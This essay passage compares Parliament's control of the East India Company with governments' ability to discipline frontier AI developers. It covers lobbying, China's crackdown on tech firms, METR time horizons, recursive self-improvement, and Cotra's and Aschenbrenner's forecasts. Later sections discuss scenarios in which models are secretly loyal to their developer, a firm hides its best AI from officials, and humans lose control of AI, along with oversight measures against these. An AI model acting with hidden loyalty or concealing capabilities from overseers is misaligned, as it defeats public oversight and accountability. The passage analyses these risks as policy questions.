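Philips left out MPs whose only connection to the Company was owning stock, and there were rarely more than 100 of them. Adding 100 to his total for 1784 gives 160 of 558 MPs, or about 29%. Even at the peak in 1806, the combined share would have been about 31%. Dalrymple's figure of 40% for shareholders alone therefore looks high, though he applies it to the 1770s, before Philips's count begins. The rival figure of nearly a quarter is easier to believe, but Marcuzzi and Terzi do not make clear which year it describes.

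Dalrymple also says that around one in 20 members sat on the Company's board. That cannot be right for any one moment in the eighteenth century, because a twentieth of the Commons was about 28 people and the Company had only 24 directors. The Spectator's *Parliamentary Influence of the East India Company* gives a firmer count for January 1831, when ten directors and 51 other shareholders and connected members sat in the Commons. That total is one short of Philips's 62. Eighteen members had served the Company in India, and six of them drew Company pensions. Directors and shareholders in Parliament together held 100 votes at the Company's meetings, backed by stock worth about £220,000.

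Having a stake in the Company did not determine how an MP voted. In November 1783, when Fox proposed to hand the Company to commissioners, 58 MPs belonged to Philips's East India groups. Forty-one of them supported Fox and thirteen opposed him. Twelve of his supporters deserted him after he introduced his plan, but at least half of the East India MPs still backed a bill that would have abolished the directors. The Spectator warned its readers that MPs had other interests, which might pull them the opposite way.

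Historians disagree about how much these members achieved. *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* counts about 45 nabobs, men who had come home rich from India, between 1784 and 1790, and says they had little effect on Indian legislation because they never acted together. Philips agrees that East India members seldom cooperated on other matters, but thinks they put great pressure on governments over India. He found that the directors' power rose and fell with the number of East India members, peaking between 1802 and 1806. This suggests that the members strengthened the directors but doesn't prove it, because a thriving Company could have both won more arguments with ministers and helped more of its friends into Parliament.

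The Company's influence is easiest to see in the design of Pitt's reforms. After the outcry against Fox, Pitt concluded that he must not touch the directors' right to make appointments. He discussed his first bill with the directors and a committee of shareholders before introducing it in January 1784, and told the Commons he was acting "by consent and not by violence". That bill failed by eight votes. The act he passed later that year gave ministers control of the Company's political decisions but, like the bill, left appointments to the directors.

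### Lobbyists and super PACs

AI firms try to influence legislators mainly through lobbying and election spending. According to Dalrymple, the biggest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and employed about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Most of that money came from firms with many interests besides AI.

In the US congressional elections of November 2026, AI money went mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks with opposite aims dominated. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report.

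| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and combined AI money with the larger sums from the cryptocurrency industry. The day after the vote, the side those industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Nine days later White (2026),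 in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, still found that most of the money in competitive races had gone to losers. Her totals don't show how AI money did on its own.

The AI groups' worst defeat was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Republicans generally did badly that year, so AI money may have had little to do with those defeats.

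Primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates, are cheaper to influence because fewer people vote. According to figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), relayed by HR NEWS, the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future had its biggest success in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost a primary for Congress. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so spending more does not by itself explain the result. Bores's law still takes effect in January 2027.

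Defeating Bores may have been meant partly as a warning to other legislators. If some of them dropped plans to regulate AI after June, the money had an effect that election results won't show. But Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help, so sponsoring such a law evidently doesn't have to end a career.

The two networks differ most over whether Congress should pass one national standard that overrides state laws. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. The AI industry is more divided over regulation than the Company was after Fox's bills appeared. In the 1780s no rival company was paying to elect MPs who would regulate the Company more strictly.

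Technology companies donated to Trump's inauguration, and Dalrymple links those donations to Trump's order against state AI rules and to tariff exemptions. The donations may have helped, but Trump's administration also had its own reasons to want faster AI development. A firm can get what it wants from a government that already agrees with it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the money changed anything.

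### The belief that restraint costs too much

Ministers may spare a firm even when it has no particular leverage over them, because they think the alternative is worse. When Parliament debated in 1833 whether the Company should go on governing India, the historian Thomas Macaulay, then a junior minister, admitted that the Company was an anomaly. But he feared that if ministers took over its appointments in India, they could use the jobs to win political support at home. He wanted a body that was "not a tool of the Treasury, not a tool of the Opposition".

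Philips thinks Members of Parliament did not realise how far the Board of Control already dominated the Company's directors. The Company kept its role partly because Parliament was trying to preserve an independence that the directors had largely lost.

The American argument for holding back is that regulation would slow AI developers down. In late September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. If officials believe that China will catch up during any pause, they will see every rule that delays a model as helping a rival. This is Marcuzzi and Terzi's logic, but it depends on what officials expect, and they could be wrong about how much a particular rule would delay developers.

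The administration's treatment of Anthropic shows that it was not afraid to confront a leading developer. It has held back on general rules for the industry, but it has been willing to accept some disruption when it wanted something from a particular firm.

Several leading developers have asked for more restraint than the government wants to impose. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Developers may need the government's help even to restrain themselves, because competitors who agree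 to slow down could be breaking competition law.

The Company never asked Parliament to limit its power in India, but for two centuries it asked the state to punish the unlicensed traders who competed with it, and it defended its monopoly as a public service. That history gives some support to the suspicion that AI developers want regulation to protect themselves from newcomers. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one, and a limit on the pace of progress could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. In November 2026 Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed a policy essay by an OpenAI executive as the work of a company seeking "policies for its own benefit".

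A proposal's content is a better guide than its author's motives. California's law applies to the developers of the largest models, so it burdens the leaders and exempts most newcomers. Requiring every developer to buy a costly licence would burden newcomers most. OpenAI's request for national rules is harder to interpret because its president, Greg Brockman, finances a group that wants light federal regulation, possibly in place of state laws. Brockman gives his own money, and he and the company may disagree, but a weak national standard could satisfy both.

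Whatever the developers' motives, these requests make it less likely that Washington has held back only because it feared their resistance. If that were the only reason, it would have accepted their offer.

### China's campaign against its technology firms

China's government acted against its largest internet firms between 2020 and 2022, when it had both the capacity and the will to discipline them. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, a founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of having a "pawnshop mentality". Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $310 billion. Regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start.

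| Firm | First public measure | Time since the trigger | Later fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Regulators halted its share sale, November 2020 | 10 days after Ma's speech | About $985 million, July 2023 |
| Alibaba | Competition inquiry, December 2020 | Two months after Ma's speech | $2.75 billion, April 2021 |
| Didi | Data-security review, July 2021 | Two days after its New York listing | About $1.2 billion, July 2022 |

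The firms could afford the fines. Alibaba's equalled 4% of its annual sales in China, not far above the 3% maximum that the European Commission can impose on an AI developer. Other measures did more damage. Regulators made Ant restructure its business, and Ma largely disappeared from public view and later gave up control of the company. Within days of Didi's listing in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove the taxi-hailing service, and the company left the exchange a year later.

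Disciplining companies such as Alibaba harmed China's economy, though it is hard to say by how much. Alibaba's New York shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, but pandemic lockdowns, a property slump, rising interest rates and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges also contributed to the fall. Investors learned that a profitable company could lose much of its business in a few weeks, which probably discouraged some of them from funding new companies.

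The government then eased off. In March 2022 a vice-premier, Liu He, promised support for the markets and said that officials should finish their work on internet platforms soon. Didi could register new users again from January 2023. In February 2025 Ma shook Xi Jinping's hand at a televised meeting of business leaders. The founder of the AI company DeepSeek also attended.

Dalrymple takes the campaign as proof that a modern state can master its corporations. It is good evidence that China can, but the firms it targeted were easier to do without than a frontier AI developer might be. State banks could lend in Ant's place, and people could take other taxis. Even with few legal limits on its power, the government was weighing what it would lose by disciplining firms. It was much gentler with makers of chips and other technology it needed for its contest with the United States. When growth slowed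 and AI became part of that contest, it wanted private technology firms on its side again.

The United States could not copy the method even if it wanted to. When Hegseth tried to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, a judge blocked him within a month. American firms have better protection from arbitrary punishment than Ma had, so officials usually need a law and a defensible reason before they act.

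### When forbearance becomes escape

A government that chooses not to discipline a firm this year still has control if it could act next year and would accept the sacrifices involved. The firm is starting to escape that control if those sacrifices grow the longer the government waits.

Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that waiting makes a firm harder to discipline, because it gains power and sets precedents in the meantime. The Company's history supports them only in part. In 1767 Parliament could have set conditions on the government of Bengal without lending the Company money, but by 1773 it was also rescuing the company it wanted to reform. After 1784, though, discipline seems to have become easier. The Board of Control learned the Company's business, private merchants wanted its trade, and from 1806 the Company had fewer supporters in the Commons. Parliament took away more in 1813 and 1833 than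 it had dared to in 1773, although in 1833 it had to promise the shareholders a generous dividend.

Regulating AI developers appears to be getting less politically risky in late 2026. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good. Democrats won the House, and Senator Ed Markey warned technology executives to expect a flood of subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). President Trump can still veto bills, so the elections are more likely to produce investigations than laws at first. The election results also count against Marcuzzi and Terzi's view that measures which hold back a national champion are unlikely to last politically.

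The economic cost of disciplining an AI developer is probably rising as agencies and businesses build AI into more of their work. Marcuzzi and Terzi's most useful advice is to reduce dependence on the firm without weakening it. For example, a government can keep a second supplier in business and write data access and compatibility with other systems into its contracts while it is still an important customer. NASA's support for alternatives to SpaceX shows the limits of this approach, since SpaceX still launched 94% of American mass to orbit in 2025.

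The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude is a baseline for measuring the trend. If a similar removal a few years from now needed two years, or officials kept granting exceptions because no other model would do, disciplining a developer would have become harder for the state, even if no developer had ever disobeyed an order.

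## Could AI developers outrun or outgrow the state?

A government that delays action against AI developers assumes it will still be able to act later. Developers could undermine that assumption in two ways. A developer outruns the state if its models change faster than officials, legislators and courts respond. It outgrows the state if it gains resources of its own that the state cannot match. A small company might outrun its regulators for years without outgrowing the state, and would still have to close if a court ordered it to. The East India Company of the 1760s is mainly an example of outgrowing, since it had an army and revenue in Bengal, where the Crown had little of its own.

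### How far AI advances while a government responds

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to attempt most of them, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that links a task's length to an agent's chance of success. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

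Recent estimates have the horizon doubling about every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives METR's figure for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Dividing a government's response lag by four months therefore gives a rough idea of how far AI moves in the meantime. The supply-chain case took 6.8 months from Anthropic's designation to the appeal ruling, so:

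6.8 ÷ 4 = 1.7 doublings, and 2^1.7 ≈ 3.2

Over that time, the length of task that AI can complete would roughly triple.

| Response | From | To | Lag | Four-month doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive | Order received, 12 June 2026 | Models offline | Under 7 hours | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Supply-chain case | Designation, March 2026 | Appeal ruling, September 2026 | 6.8 months | 1.7 | About 3 times |
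| Illinois's audits | 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years | 6 | 64 times |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 16 | About 60,000 times |
| East India Company | Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | Regulating Act, 1773 | About 8 years | 24 | About 17 million times |

The first row measures how fast a firm obeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:12 a.m. It might be fairer to count from 9 June, when Anthropic published its safety report on the two models, but that is still only three days. Anthropic understood that officials acted because they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on a product already in use. Officials would have less to react to if a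 developer kept a model to itself.

In the supply-chain case, the Pentagon's exclusion was in force while the judges considered it. When courts take a long time to decide, the delay benefits whichever side wins the first temporary ruling.

The wait for Illinois's audits is at least partly deliberate, since legislators often give firms time to prepare, but it could still matter a great deal because models may improve so much in the meantime. If the length of tasks they can complete doubled six times from 16 hours, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Even at the slow end of METR's range, task length would grow about 25-fold in two years.

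The last two rows only convert years into doublings, because the four-month pace is recent. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling. At that pace, the EU's five years would contain nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so the EU responded to those models faster than the table suggests. In the Company's case, a 17-million-fold increase would turn a 16-hour task into one taking more than 100,000 working years, which is no longer meaningful as a single task.

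METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers who checked successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Many of the newest models had no published time horizon in October 2026. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR ran out of hard enough tests even though it has better access and more expertise than most regulators.

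The horizon does not measure political power. A developer whose model can complete a 32-hour programming task isn't twice as able to ignore a judge as one whose model can complete a 16-hour task. Power over a government depends on what the government needs, who else can supply it, and whether people obey the government's orders. A longer horizon might change all of these or none. The government can often buy the same model and increase its own abilities too.

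If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will double the same number of times during every seven-month court case, so governments would always be behind by a constant factor. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the horizon would double nearly seven times during the same case and be about 110 times longer by the end. The argument that developers could outrun the state is therefore much stronger if AI progress accelerates, and the argument that they could outgrow it depends on that acceleration.

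### Cotra's argument, step by step

In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, set out the argument that AI developers could outgrow the state in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She begins with the need to defend against other people's AI. Software developers already need AI to find and fix the flaws that such AI can find, and she expects auditors, police forces and armies to need it for similar reasons.

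Several firms could now supply that AI. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for a couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in capability. Neither human institutions nor other firms' AI might then be able to defend against the leading firm's AI. If that firm were Anthropic, people would have to "rely entirely on Claude" to protect themselves from Claude.

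She sees two possibilities from there. The police and armed forces might come to depend on this one firm, and if its models were secretly loyal to the firm or its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the firm might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Better models help research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down |
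| A lead of months becomes a large lead in capability | The acceleration lasts, and rivals cannot quickly copy the leader |
| Nobody else's AI can check the leader's | The lead extends beyond programming to policing, weapons and persuasion |
| The state relies on the leader's systems | It has no adequate substitute and cannot verify whom the models obey |
| Or the leader keeps its best systems to itself | Officials do not find out in time, or cannot stop the firm when they do |

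The second step follows from simple arithmetic. If two firms are on the same path and one is ahead, the ratio between their capabilities is:

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a developer three months ahead of a rival has models that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the rival's can. With the same lead, the ratio rises to 8 if the doubling time falls to one month, and to 64 if it falls to half a month.

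The follower still reaches the leader's present position three months later. A large ratio therefore gives the leader lasting power only if it uses those three months to do something that its rivals and the state cannot undo. The LessWrong post *Will there be an AI hegemon?* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which others can no longer organise against a firm. It argues that speed is crucial, because would-be conquerors such as Napoleon usually failed once they slowed down and gave threatened states time to form coalitions. A transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be much less likely to produce a dominant firm if it took ten years.

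A firm might also outgrow the state economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether a single company could do this and finds it less likely than a country doing so, "but strikingly plausible". The post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* points to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. At that rate, revenue would have passed US federal receipts of $5.2 trillion about a year after reaching $65 billion. But customers would then be paying one firm as much as the federal government collects in a year, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already transformed the economy. Even then, revenue alone would not put Anthropic beyond the reach of the courts.

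### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

The best attempt to put numbers on Cotra's first step is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists and AI researchers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It defines self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI speeds up its own progress even if developers add no more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Improvements may get harder to find, so this loop has to be strong enough to overcome that.

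They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

The first term is about 1, because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They get about 6.5 for the last term using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

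They have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in programming. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required AI to make researchers about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work.

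This is weak reassurance, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, and all of it came from those eight points, the rate would be about 9%. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

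Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's part in the research is growing quickly:

- In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
- An OpenAI chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog has the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

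The last two figures measure how much AI the researchers use, which could grow much faster than their output of discoveries. All three figures come from the developers, which have commercial reasons to advertise AI's usefulness.

There are also reasons to expect bottlenecks. AI agents may be making the easy improvements first, like the robot in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) that picks only the low-hanging apples. New algorithms may need larger training runs before they are worth much, and even the best researchers need computing power for experiments. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted exponential growth at a steady rate much better than growth at a rising rate, but those data predate most of the change in how developers work.

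Acceleration might also stay narrow. Models could improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at everything else. A firm with such models might have extraordinary hacking tools but no unusual ability in politics, policing or weapons manufacture. Cotra's argument would then fail at its third step, although the hacking tools alone could do serious damage.

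Two of the nine, Whitfill and Cunningham, also wrote METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), where they say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". A clear signal may also come too late. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and can be rapid without amplifying itself at all. On this evidence, self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but nobody outside the developers can say with much confidence how close it is.

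### Data centres, chips, power and staff

No London official could reach the Company's soldiers and treasuries in Bengal. An AI developer's equivalent assets are mostly data centers, which draw as much electricity as a city and take a year or more to build. The developer cannot hide them or move them quickly. Most of their chips come from Nvidia, an American company that relies on factories in Taiwan, and the US government already controls the chips' export. Even a superhuman model needs data centers and electricity to run, so a state that can cut off the electricity can stop it.

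Even minor authorities can obstruct the construction of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Opponents have stopped projects worth $85 billion over three years. These objections limit the computing power that a runaway firm would need, though nobody designed them to discipline AI developers.

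Some of that computing power is moving abroad. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* mentions plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An American court order would still bind the company that ran them, but US officials could not walk in and switch them off. A developer's trained model is also a file that someone could copy to another country within hours. The copy would need a large data centre to do much, so chip controls would still matter.

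States can also control developers through their staff. The June directive applied directly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and researchers can resign, refuse to help or tell the authorities what their employer is doing. Automation may weaken these checks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI agents. States can't restrict an agent by nationality, and nobody can count on it to report a crime. But agents can't run without computers, so automation would make control of data centres more important and control of staff less so.

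Physically shutting down a firm's AI would pose different problems in Cotra's two scenarios. If the armed forces rely on one firm's AI, officials know about it and could shut it down, but they would be disabling their own defences. If the firm keeps its best AI secret, a shutdown would disrupt the public much less because nobody outside the firm would be using it, but officials would have difficulty finding out about it in time. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared.

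The law is also weaker in the second scenario. Export controls, the fastest instrument so far, would affect a secret model only if the firm's foreign staff had access to it or the firm transferred it abroad. A developer that let only American employees run the model, in the United States, might not have to stop. Congress could close that gap by letting officials suspend dangerous training or internal use, with quick review by a court.

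### Rivals and the state's own AI

Rivals that stay close behind the leader are the simplest protection against relying on one firm, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed. But as Cotra points out, close competition also leaves the leading firm less time to make its models safe.

The government can also use the leading firm's AI against the firm. It might run a copy on its own computers and use it to look for signs that the firm was concealing something. Regularly receiving new copies would do much to keep the state's AI capabilities close to the firm's. But during a rapid acceleration, a copy only a few months old could be far out of date, and officials would need to know that the model was not protecting the firm.

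American officials already worry about that kind of loyalty. The Pentagon objected to restrictions that Anthropic had openly declared, and hidden ones would be much harder to find. Excluding Anthropic also let the Pentagon avoid the dependence that Cotra's first scenario requires.

Cotra proposes two rules. Developers would have to sell any model they use internally, and would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would check both. The first rule would stop a firm from secretly gaining a large lead over everyone else, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and that Anthropic gave it to fewer customers. A duty to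 sell Mythos 5 to anyone would have spread the abilities that worried the government in June. A better version might require developers to give inspectors and several government agencies, but not the public, access to every internal model.

The second rule, if it works, is harder to evade because it would apply however far ahead a firm was. It requires a reliable test of what a model will do when its developer tells it to break the law, and it assumes that developers can control their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Losing control would be a problem for the developer as well as the state.

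### Aschenbrenner's forecast that the state would take charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would become more involved in AI development, not lose control of it. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He expected some form of government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He thought this need not be literal nationalisation, since developers might work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government.

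His model was the response to COVID-19. Officials ignored the danger until March 2020, and then within weeks the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars. He expected the response to AI to be late and crude too, but dramatic.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alarming demonstrations, perhaps autonomous hacking | AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems |
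| A sombre mood in Washington around 2026–27 | A task force and new talks with China, but a president who vows never to "stifle" AI |
| Leading developers "voluntarily" merge | They remain competitors, and six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord |
| Developers work closely with the military | Several have Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon has excluded one of the leaders |
| Congress provides trillions | Private investors still provide most of the money |

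Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become heavily involved, and roughly right about when. But their involvement has so far taken a quite different form, since the Pentagon pushed out a leading developer that he would have expected it to bring in. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the opportunities of AI, more than its risks, were driving political decisions. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, though, and one frightening incident could quickly change the political mood.

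The atomic bomb is an imperfect guide, partly because only a government would pay for one in 1942, whereas AI developers can raise money on that scale themselves. The New Atlantis cites a figure that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of national income at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. It compares that with the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a single private data-centre programme. Washington therefore has less to offer AI developers and would have to rely more on legal orders.

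The history Aschenbrenner cites also supports the worry about response lags. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941, about 28 months later. In between, the committee in charge ignored a British report for months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, a delay that long would allow about seven doublings, or 128-fold growth. Aschenbrenner admits that the government might realize what is happening only in the middle of an intelligence explosion, his term for very rapid self-improvement. In that case, a firm could be ahead of the state for a while even if his forecast came true.

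Critics object that such a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that presenting AI as a national security race makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. If officials take over AI development because they have read that a takeover is inevitable, the takeover is poor evidence that the forecast was right about its inevitability.

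A government project would give the state far more control over the firms that joined it. It would also bring the best researchers and chips into one organisation, leaving the state no close rival to turn to. Ministers would then depend on a single set of models, and on the few hundred people who understood them, as completely as in Cotra's first scenario. Aschenbrenner relies on the military chain of command, Congress and the courts to keep such a project in check, but these institutions could do so only if they could tell what the project's models were trained to do.
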